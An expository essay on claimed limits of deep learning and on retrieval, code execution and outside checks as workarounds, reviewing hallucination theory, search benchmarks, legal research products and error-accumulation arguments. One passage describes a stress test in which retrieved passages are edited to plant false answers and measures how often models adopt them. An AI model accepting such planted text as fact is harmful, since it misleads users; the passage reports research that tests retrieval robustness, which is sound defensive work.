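# Retrieval, tools and outside checks as workarounds for the limits of deep learning

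## The limits skeptics named, the stall they forecast and the remedy they proposed

Deep learning is a way of programming computers by example. An engineer sets up a neural network, a large mathematical function with many layers of simple units, and a training procedure adjusts the connections until the network's outputs match the examples. Deep learning became the dominant approach to artificial intelligence after 2012, when the network AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest to recognize objects in photographs. Its best-known products are now large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

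Early skeptics of deep learning argued that neural networks invent facts and reason unreliably, that progress would therefore stall, and that the remedy was to combine the networks with older, rule-based AI. Developers have since connected language models to search engines, code interpreters, proof checkers and other ordinary software, and the combined systems have kept improving. Whether this supports or undermines the skeptics' case depends on what they predicted. Their texts, including those by Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who wrote most of the well-known ones, vary more than the later debate suggests.

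### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A 300-word answer takes several hundred rounds. Training on an enormous body of writing slightly adjusts the network's connections so that, at each position, the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Later stages of training reward answers that people prefer or that turn out correct. Current models often write pages of intermediate reasoning before they answer, but they still produce all of this text one token at a time.

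No step in that loop checks a record of facts. The model produces true and false sentences in the same way, and it may well give a higher probability to a false one that resembles what people usually write in that context. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gave two examples from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. In one, the prompt was written as if by someone who had dropped off clothes at the dry cleaner's, had yet to pick them up, and wanted to know where they were. GPT-2 continued with "at my mom's house". In the other, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, and GPT-2 put the total at seventeen. Both answers are the right kind of thing, a place and a number, but both are wrong. A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

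The other weakness is *reasoning brittleness*, or failure on longer, rarer or reworded versions of problems that a system otherwise solves. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, compared a language model to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so doesn't help with 13 × 14. He granted that the comparison is rough, since models do generalize to some degree. But they did much better on four-digit multiplications than on six-digit ones, and they often gave the original answer to a riddle after one detail was changed. In a well-known riddle, a doctor cannot operate on a boy "because he's my son", and the solution is that the doctor is the boy's mother. ChatGPT gave the same solution to a variant in which the mother was dead.

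*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) describes a 1997 experiment that shows the problem. Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks correctly copied other even numbers, but they turned 15 into 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last output unit never had to produce a 1 during training. In Marcus's terms, networks are good at interpolation (filling in between known examples) but bad at extrapolation (going beyond the region the examples cover). His networks had three layers and were, as he said, simpler than later ones. A large part of the dispute is over how far the lesson applies to a model trained on much of the internet, because very few questions lie far outside so many examples.

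In 2024 Marcus also wrote that language models cannot check their own work. That seems too strong, because a model can review what it wrote and sometimes catch a mistake. But the same network, with the same gaps, produces both the original text and the review, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an outside check.

### What networks could not do

The 2018 paper listed ten limits. Marcus wrote that deep learning needs huge amounts of data, transfers poorly to new settings, has no natural way to represent hierarchical structure such as clauses within clauses, and struggles with inferences that go beyond the text. He added that it is opaque, makes little use of existing knowledge, does not separate causes from correlations, and assumes a stable world. Its answers often cannot be trusted, and engineers find it hard to build on. In one experiment the paper cited, Robin Jia and Percy Liang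 added one irrelevant sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. In another, researchers at the company Vicarious slightly moved the paddle in the video game Breakout, and a network that had mastered the game began to fail.

Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", which makes the limits observations about the systems of 2017. Later systems could overcome them without proving anyone wrong. Marcus later made stronger claims. In 2020 he wrote that AI systems which do not reason over structured internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2", and that waiting for such models to emerge from ever more training text was like waiting for a miracle. By 2024 he believed that the unreliability of generative AI "can never be solved". So a defender who says that the skeptics named the limits correctly has to specify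 whether they mean the limits of existing systems or permanent ones. Marcus had strong evidence for the "thus far" claims when he wrote them, but the claim that the limits are permanent needs an argument about what no future network could do. The copying experiment is too small to support such an argument.

In 2020, Marcus thought that a Transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, made a poor front end for a separate reasoning program because it did not turn text into the kind of structured description such a program could use. He repeated the doubt on Christmas Day 2022 in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* (Marcus, 2022), which made seven predictions about OpenAI's next model. One of them, which *Communications of the ACM* also published, was that the model's output still would not be something "one can reliably hook up to downstream programs".

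He had some grounds for this. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) recounts a trial that Marcus and the computer scientist Doug Lenat described in 2023. They asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to translate a question about touching a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date into the formal language of Cyc, Lenat's database of common-sense rules. The result looked right at first, but it had the date touching the object. Yet connecting models to programs soon became routine. Marcus himself cites an example in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026), a ChatGPT extension that passed users' questions, such as the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, to the calculating service Wolfram Alpha. The 2022 prediction said "reliably", so this doesn't strictly refute it, but the limit that would have ruled out the workarounds gave way early.

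### What was supposed to stall

"Deep learning may well be approaching a wall", Marcus wrote in 2018. He did not say when it would get there or how to measure its progress. He separately warned of an "AI winter", a collapse in popularity and funding if self-driving cars and chatbots disappointed people.

Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, made the bolder forecast that a winter was coming "perhaps sooner rather than later". His evidence was partly fading enthusiasm, including how often the deep learning advocate Andrew Ng posted on Twitter (0.8 times a day in 2016, under 0.3 by May 2018). His technical argument was that deep learning does not scale. He argued that image recognition had stopped improving much at about a hundred times AlexNet's computing power, and that more computing would help little without far more data, which in practice only simulated games could supply.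 That premise about data did not last, because ordinary text turned out to be a vast supply that needs no labeling, since the next word serves as the label. By early 2020 Google had trained a chatbot, Meena, on 341 gigabytes of text.

The most quantitative forecast had nothing to do with reasoning. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, started from a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The number of connections in a network has to grow in step with the number of training examples, *n*, and the cost of training is proportional to the product of the two, so cost grows as *n*². Error falls at best as 1/√*n*, which means that doubling performance takes four times the data. Hence

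computation ∝ performance⁴

at the least. They then collected 1,058 research papers to see what had happened in practice. For ImageNet the exponent came out near 9, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. At an exponent of 9, halving the error rate takes about 500 times the computation. Progress "along current lines", they concluded, was becoming unsustainable economically, technically and environmentally. This is a conditional forecast, and it leaves two ways out: more efficient methods, which Thompson and colleagues called for, and a willingness to pay far more than anyone had in 2020.

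In March 2022, Marcus returned to the idea of a wall in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus. By then, researchers at OpenAI had found "scaling laws", regular improvements in a model's word predictions as its size and training data grow. Marcus replied that predicting words is a poor measure of comprehension, that the laws were only observed trends and might not hold, and that tests of models larger than GPT-3 had shown weak gains in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". He did not extend this forecast to AI as a whole, and said he felt optimistic about AI for the first time in 40 years because interest in hybrid systems was growing.

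In *Not on the Best Path*, a later interview with Hoffmann for a computing magazine, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the flexibility of a human mind. Nothing that happened in 2023 or 2024 could have refuted that claim, since scaling could fall short of AGI and still produce large gains for many years. The 2022 wording, about limits that deep learning may "already" be meeting, is a different claim and can be tested, though "may" and "perhaps" soften it. Marcus gave a firm date only in 2024, in a forecast about the market, when he expected the generative AI bubble to begin bursting within twelve months.

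### The remedy

Symbolic AI, the older tradition, represents things by symbols and works on them with explicit rules. Marcus's Nautilus essay gives the example that if *x* = *y* + 2 and *y* = 12, then *x* = 14. The rule works for any value of *y*, including values no one has tried, whereas the copying network could not generalize in this way. But symbolic systems do badly with photographs, speech and ordinary language, where nobody can write down all the rules. A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system combines symbolic rules with neural networks.

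In the 2018 paper, Marcus included hybrids among four suggestions and wanted to keep deep learning as "one tool among many". In 2020 he called hybrids "necessary for robust intelligence, but not sufficient". He also called for a large store of abstract knowledge (some of it built in from the start), machinery to reason with that knowledge, and internal models that track people and objects as events unfold.

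This is a demanding program, but Marcus's examples of existing hybrids set a much lower bar. They included Google Search, a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube with the help of a conventional algorithm, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which paired neural networks with a search through possible moves. If those qualify, a chatbot with a calculator probably does too. In a footnote, Belle and Marcus call it a "nuanced point of debate" whether attaching an interpreter for the programming language Python counts in just the same way as attaching a logic solver, but they don't resolve it. The prescription therefore has a weak form, in which some rule-based software works alongside the network, and a strong form, in which explicit knowledge and world models are at the core. When Marcus reissued his GPT-4 list for GPT-5, he still predicted that the strong form would be needed and said he had been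 right the first time.

Many researchers share at least the skeptics' general outlook. Most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence, according to *Scientific American*. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), disagrees. He has argued since 2019 that general methods with more computing power keep beating systems into which people build their own knowledge, and he told *Nature* that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". His objection applies most to systems with hand-built knowledge, and less to tools such as a Python interpreter, which contains no one's theory of the world.

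### How one essay can be both right and wrong

The treatment of arithmetic in Marcus's Nautilus essay shows why a limit, a forecast and a prescription need to be judged separately. Marcus wrote that deep learning on its own "continues to struggle even in domains as orderly as ...", which was an accurate account of a limit in 2022. His next sentence says that a hybrid "may have more power than either system on its own", a cautious prescription that anyone can confirm by giving a language model a calculator. The forecast of scaling limits appears earlier in the essay and rests partly on similar evidence, poor scores in reasoning, but the models of the following years reasoned far better than the ones he had examined. The weakness in arithmetic was real, but it did not produce a stall, because later networks could be trained to do arithmetic better or a program could do it for them.

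One can also accept some of these claims without the others. Thompson and colleagues forecast a slowdown without calling for symbolic methods. Piekniewski agreed with much of Marcus's criticism, but he proposed a network that predicts everything its sensors will receive next. And a tool can still be useful after the limit it worked around is gone, just as people who can multiply well still use calculators.

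### Four workarounds

A workaround, as the word is used here, is something outside the network that lets a system succeed where the model alone fails. "The model alone" means the trained network together with any reasoning it writes out. Four kinds matter most:

- *Retrieval* fetches documents and places them in the model's input, as when someone asks a chatbot whether the trains are running today and software looks up the operator's notices before the model answers.
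- *Code execution* has the model write a short program that other software runs, for example to work out the interest on a thirty-year mortgage.
- An *outside verifier* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, much as an online shop rejects a card number whose digits do not add up correctly.
- *Test-time search* spends computation on many attempts and then selects among them, like trying every key on a ring until one opens the door.

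A scaffold, or harness, is the ordinary software that gives a model its tools, instructions, memory and retries. Many products combine all four workarounds in one scaffold, which makes it hard to tell which part improved the results.

### Two measurements

One way to measure what tools add is to give the same model the same test with and without them. The difference between the scores, the *tool gap*, applies only to that model at that time. It can't show whether the weakness belongs to deep learning in general or only to the current network. The gap also depends on the test. No model can answer questions about this morning's news without looking it up, so a test on that news will produce a large gap however well the model reasons. A small gap could mean either that the model doesn't need the tools or that it can't use them properly.

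The other measurement tracks the model's score without outside help from one generation to the next. This addresses the stall forecasts more directly, but scores can also rise because test questions have leaked into the training data. A model that takes a test without tools may still have had outside help during training, by learning from answers that a program or a proof checker had graded. The unaided score is also a poor measure of what people can get done with the whole system.

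Some invented scores show how the two work together:

| | Older model alone | Older model with tools | Newer model alone | Newer model with tools | Tool gap, older to newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 20 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 40 to 20 |
| Case B | 20 | 60 | 25 | 90 | 40 to 65 |

Someone who sees only the scores with tools cannot tell these histories apart. In case A, the network now does much of what the tools used to do. In case B, the network has hardly improved by itself, but the tools do not necessarily explain all of the gain. If the tool is the same Python interpreter at both dates, the newer model must be writing better programs, and its score without tools does not measure that improvement.

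## Web search and legal databases as a remedy for invented facts

Retrieval is the workaround aimed most directly at hallucination. How much it can help depends partly on why language models invent facts, and there is now a fairly precise theory of that.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. The researchers attribute such answers partly to how models learn from text and partly to how developers grade them.

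In the first stage of training, a network learns which texts are likely. Kalai and colleagues relate this to an easier task, telling valid statements from plausible errors. Take a collection in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random errors. A language model can sort them, because it gives each statement a probability. The sorting rule accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

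error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − *V*/*E* − δ

where *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small, since the model could otherwise improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down. *V*/*E* is also small for something like birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. So if a model cannot sort the true statements from the false ones, it will also write false ones.

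Birthdays follow no pattern, so a network cannot work out one it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many it has missed. If a fifth of the butterflies a collector has caught belong to species she has caught only once, the chance that the next one is a new species is about a fifth. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the network should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after training on that text.

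This is a much stronger argument than Marcus's small copying experiment. It holds even if the training text contains no errors, and it doesn't depend on the Transformer design or on predicting one word at a time. But it doesn't show that hallucination is permanent, because it covers only the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a table of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know".

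Later training could teach a model to reply that way too, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess always has a better expected score than an admission of ignorance. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They suggest telling the model that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, for some stated threshold *t*. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering then earns on average

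*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90% likely to be right.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how much guessing contributes to false answers. It reports scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for models without web access. The small model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. Its successor, GPT-5 Thinking Mini, got 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer about half of the questions. A ranking by accuracy would put the older model ahead, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. So developers can remove a lot of hallucination without adding anything outside the network. But when a model declines to answer, the user still lacks the fact, which retrieval is meant to supply.

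### From a fixed pipeline to a model that searches

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its usual name, often shortened to RAG. Their system worked in a fixed order:

1. To build the index, they cut the Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts on related subjects get similar lists.
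2. When a question came in, another network turned it into a list of the same kind.
3. Software multiplied the question's numbers by each passage's numbers, added up the products, and ranked the passages by the total.
4. The system joined the best few passages to the question, each in turn, and passed the combined text to a language model called BART.
5. BART computed how likely each possible answer was given each passage, and the system averaged the results, giving more weight to passages that had matched the question better.

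In symbols, the last step is

*p*(answer | question) ≈ Σ *p*(passage | question) × *p*(answer | question, passage)

with the sum running over the top-ranked passages. Current products usually also have the model cite the pages it used, so that a reader can check them.

On real questions that people had typed into Google, the system gave the exact expected answer 44.5% of the time. T5, a model that answered from memory, scored 34.5%, although it had 11 billion connections to BART's 400 million. Lewis and colleagues could also update the system's information by swapping in a newer index, without retraining. They called the system a hybrid because it combines two kinds of memory, one in the network's connections and one in the passages. The parts that search and write are both neural networks, and nothing in the system reasons with explicit rules.

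Engineers have since improved nearly every step. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that combine embeddings with keyword matching, which is better for proper names and product codes, and systems that rewrite a badly worded question before searching or use a second model to reorder the results. But a pipeline that searches only once cannot recover from a bad first query. It also does poorly on questions like "Where was the director of this film born?", because the most useful search needs the director's name, which the system must first find by reading.

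The larger change is that the model now runs the search. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe this as a loop in which the model chooses at each step whether to search, reason further, use another tool, or stop and answer. Any result is added to the text the model reads before its next choice. Developers can prompt a model to work this way with written instructions, or train it by letting it search and rewarding correct final answers.

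Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, compared the two approaches. They gave ten models 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in the United States, Canada and Australia, such as who is eligible for a benefit or when a payment is due. Retrieving documents once, in a fixed way, raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point over answering from memory. Letting the models conduct their own searches raised it by ten points. Searching several times also gives a model more chances to find the right page, so the models' choices may not explain the whole difference. Still, access to documents helped these models very little until they could direct the search themselves, so the benefit of this workaround depends heavily on the model.

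### Short questions and everyday use

GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI released in August 2025, got 55% of the SimpleQA questions right from memory and 40% wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model reached 95.1% with web search, a tool gap of about 40 points. About 3% of the test's questions probably contain errors, so there is little left to gain. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, had scored 54% from memory, so the network had hardly improved on this test and nearly all of the gain came from search. This history looks like case B in the invented scores above.

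*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the test's makers picked questions by trying them on GPT-4 and looking for failures, which partly explains why the gap is so large. On subjects that many web pages cover, models can have low hallucination rates even without browsing. Fan and colleagues cite a rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 models without browsing on LongFact, a test that calls for long answers about mostly well-documented topics.

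Search is the only reliable option for facts newer than the network. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, including football transfers, new chief executives and revised drug labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, answered 23.3% of the open questions correctly from memory. With its own web search, it was right 93.5% of the time when it gave an answer.

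But access to search doesn't explain all the progress in systems that have it. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* charts errors on questions typical of real ChatGPT use. In o3's answers, 12.7% of factual claims were wrong, compared with 4.5% in GPT-5 Thinking's. The share of answers with at least one major error fell from 22.0% to 4.8%. Both models could search the web, and OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to browse more effectively and to hallucinate less when working from memory. Another model graded the answers and agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims, though when OpenAI examined the disagreements, the grader was right more often than the people.

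### Long answers with citations

Each SimpleQA question asks for a single fact. Fan and colleagues wrote HalluHard to be closer to professional work. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the instructions require a source for every factual claim.

A separate system checks answers in law, research and medicine by picking out individual claims, searching for the cited sources and reading their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist, is cited with the wrong details, or doesn't support the claim. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model cited SimpleQA correctly but described it as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although the SimpleQA paper requires answers that don't change over time. For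 programming, the checker reads the whole answer and looks for software packages, functions or settings that don't exist.

The table gives the percentage of claims that failed, or of whole answers in the case of programming.

| | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
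| GPT-5.2 Thinking alone | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average failure rate for Opus 4.5, the best system in the test, but left it at 30%. A true claim fails if the cited page doesn't support it, so the 30% is not the share of claims that were false. Without search, the models had to cite sources from memory, including details of little-known papers, which few experts could do. The checker also makes mistakes. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with human readers 97% of the time on whether the source was right and 88% on whether the source supported the claim. The humans agreed with each other on support 92.5% of the time. I would not read much into differences of two or three points.

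Search works much better against invented sources than against invented details. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% once it could search. The share of its claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, while GPT-5.2 Thinking's fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Part of the reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. Better scaffold software could fix this without any change to the network.

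With reasoning and search both switched off, the average rate also fell between models, from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2. So on this test, unlike on SimpleQA, a better network and access to search both reduced errors. Both models date from 2025, and their successors may well do better.

Fan and colleagues also tried to find out when models guess, using a separate set of short questions about invented artworks and papers and about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but gave wrong answers about the obscure ones. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues rather well. The training text contains just enough about a minor real painting for a guess to have some chance of being right, but nothing about an invented one.

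### Searches that never happen or miss the page

A model with web search can get an answer wrong at several stages, and the remedy depends on which one failed. Liu and colleagues designed their test to identify that stage. Each question came from a known government web page. When a model answered wrongly, they switched off its search, put that page into its input and asked again. If the answer was still wrong, the model had failed to understand the page. If it was now right, they checked the log of the first attempt to see whether the model had not searched at all, had searched without finding the page, or had found it and still answered wrongly.

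On average across the ten models, 34.5% of errors came from not searching and 37.6% from not finding the right page. Only 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's errors remained when it had the right page in its input. In one of these errors, GPT-5.4 quoted the relevant passage word for word and still chose the wrong answer.

These figures probably overstate slightly how well the models read. A model's answers vary between attempts, so it would have answered some of the questions correctly the second time even without the page. A search that missed the chosen page may also have found the same information elsewhere. But these effects are too small to account for the whole gap between 72% and less than 5%.

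More searching does not by itself make a model accurate. Gemini 3 Flash searched for 13.5% of the questions and got 62% of all questions right, while DeepSeek-V3.2 searched nearly every time and got 51%. The models did worst on local government, where they searched most, perhaps because fewer pages cover a town's parking permits than a national tax. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78%. Most answers could be found online, since five volunteers with a search engine and no time limit averaged 93% on a sample of 150 questions.

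### Pages that the model finds but does not use

Walters and colleagues studied what happens after a successful search. In one trial, on 8 August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March, but the model ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed that Chriss was chief executive, citing PayPal's website.

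Luna answered from the short extracts on the results page, without opening any of the results, in 53.6% of the trials in which it searched. To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same frozen list of ten results for each question, which always included the right page. Answers from extracts alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. For sports questions put to the open-weight models, the figures were 20.2% and 2.1%.

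A smaller experiment suggests that this isn't just because models skip reading on the questions they find hard. When the open model gemma-4-31b had to find the relevant Wikipedia page itself, it endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes. When Walters and colleagues put the same page into its input, it endorsed none. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. The much smaller qwen3-8b still endorsed 8 of 49, down from 16.

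For these remaining failures, Walters and colleagues estimated which word each network would produce if it stopped at a given layer. In the failed cases, qwen3-8b favored the player's new club in some earlier layers, but the old club overtook it in the last ones. The page therefore affected the computation, but not enough to override what the network had learned in training. Even a perfect search engine would not fix this weakness, because it is in the model itself.

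### Pages that conflict or mislead

Web searches can return contradictory, outdated or useless pages. Pham and colleagues spent eight months writing questions that lead to such results. They kept 111 of them as the hardest set, Seal-0, after several models, including GPT-4.1, got each question wrong in all of 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-5 answered 15.3% of this set correctly without search and 43.2% with it.

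Search lowered some models' scores. On a larger set of 254 questions, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 22.4% to 11.0% when Pham and colleagues pasted Google results into its input. It gained slightly on questions about 2025 but lost more than 20 points on questions about earlier years, many of which it had answered correctly from memory. R1 received the results whether it needed them or not, so the fixed pipeline is as much at fault as the model. Pasted results also lowered GPT-4.1's score slightly, from 15.0% to 14.6%, while ChatGPT's own search raised it to 20.5%.

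Even with only the right document in the input, R1 scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 48.0%. These scores are much lower than the reading scores in the government test, probably because the questions often require counting, reading charts or telling similar events apart. People find them hard too. Five researchers with unlimited access to Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50, although the best reached 64%. Pham and colleagues selected the questions for their difficulty, so the scores show what can go wrong but are a poor guide to how often it does.

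In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme case, a page that is false. They started with questions that a model had answered correctly from memory. For each question, they edited one statement in a passage supporting the right answer so that the passage supported a wrong one. In one example, they replaced the video game series Tomb Raider with Uncharted. They then counted how often the model switched from its correct answer to the planted one.

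The result depended heavily on the instructions. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the false answer about 20% of the time when told to treat the documents as the main source of truth, and about 8% of the time when allowed to rely on its own knowledge. Four models specially trained in web search adopted it far more often, roughly 48% and 38% of the time in the same two conditions. Their training may have led them to accept whatever a search returns, but they also differ from GPT-5.6 in many other ways, so the training may not be the cause.

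Together with the experiments on outdated facts, this finding makes a simple fix unlikely. Walters and colleagues found models that repeated an outdated fact from memory when the retrieved page was right, while the models tested by Zhou and colleagues replaced a correct remembered fact with a wrong one from the page. Instructing a model to rely more on its documents should reduce the first error and increase the second. The model needs a way to judge which source is better in each case, and retrieval cannot provide one because it only adds more text to judge.

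### Legal research products

Invented facts have caused the most public embarrassment in law. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* because their brief cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. They had used ChatGPT like a search engine, but it generated answers without looking anything up. The obvious remedy was to connect a language model to a database of real cases. The two largest legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, soon sold products that did this, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

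Varun Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested these products in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They registered their questions and method in advance, then put more than 200 legal questions to each product. Some questions were about law that had recently changed, and others contained a false premise. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, did so on about 33%, and GPT-4 without a legal database on about 43%.

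The databases helped, but the products were still far from free of hallucinations. A low hallucination rate could also hide incomplete answers, which made up more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's responses. A database of real cases is not enough to prevent errors. Lexis+ AI, for example, answered a question about abortion law with the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real decision that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

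LexisNexis replied that its promise had covered only the linked citations, which do lead to real documents. Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers ask. Both replies have some merit, because a link to a real case is useful and Magesh and colleagues chose questions that would expose weaknesses. But a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" will probably also expect the case to support the argument. Magesh and colleagues ran their tests in 2024, and the models in these products have changed since.

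HalluHard allows a later comparison because most of its legal questions come from the same study. It tested general web search, without a legal publisher's database, and search helped less in law than in any other field that required citations. Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell from 44.8% to 33.0%, while GPT-5.2 Thinking's rose slightly. More reasoning helped at least as much as search. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 25.7% at its highest reasoning setting without search. One likely explanation for the small benefit of search is that the networks had already learned a good deal of law, since their rates without search were far lower in law than in medicine or research.

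Invented citations have kept appearing in court. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions about them, which had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. It cannot show how often retrieval products fail, because many of the decisions don't identify the tool and nobody counts the filings in which the citations were fine. *Mata* clearly involved a chatbot without retrieval. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California case from May 2025, the lawyers had used Westlaw Precision and CoCounsel, two Thomson Reuters products, along with Google's Gemini. About nine of the 27 citations in their brief were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The order imposed about $31,000 in costs but did not establish which tool had produced which error.

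A quick search by case name would have exposed the invented cases. A real case that does not support the argument is harder to catch because someone has to read the decision. This is the kind of error that most often remains when a model uses retrieval.

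## Running code for long calculations and puzzles

Long calculations are difficult for a model because it has to carry out hundreds of small steps without a mistake. The question already contains every number and rule, so the model doesn't need a search engine to supply missing facts. Developers get around the difficulty by having the model write a program, which an ordinary computer then runs.

### How a model uses a code interpreter

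Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, set up a simple version for small open models:

1. The model reads the question and writes a program as part of its reply.
2. The scaffold finds the program in the text and runs it in a sandbox, a closed environment where faulty code can do no damage.
3. The scaffold adds the program's output, or the error message if it crashed, to the text that the model reads next.
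4. The model either answers or corrects the program and tries again, up to ten times.

Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 as *program-aided language models*. Their model turned a word problem into a short Python program, and the Python interpreter computed the answer. Most chatbots can now run code in this way, and coding agents also run tests on the code they write.

### The argument from accumulating errors

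Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known argument that small errors must ruin long answers, on a lecture slide at Harvard (LeCun, 2024). If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This equals *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the accuracy of a single step, and it shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that models which write one token at a time are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated the verdict in September 2025. He was criticizing language models rather than deep learning, and he recommended a different neural design, called JEPA, instead of a hybrid.

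The Tower of Hanoi makes the arithmetic easy to follow. In this puzzle, a stack of disks of different sizes sits on one of three pegs. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to bring the whole stack to another peg. With *N* disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability 0.999:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
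|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 6 in a quadrillion |

For an even chance at 15 disks, the model could afford only about one error in 47,000 moves.

A program helps because it keeps *n*, the number of tokens the model must get right, small. The standard program for this puzzle takes perhaps 150 tokens and works for 5 disks or 15. If each token is right with probability 0.999, the whole program is right 86% of the time. When it is right, the computer can run it to list all 32,767 moves for 15 disks with practically no risk of error.

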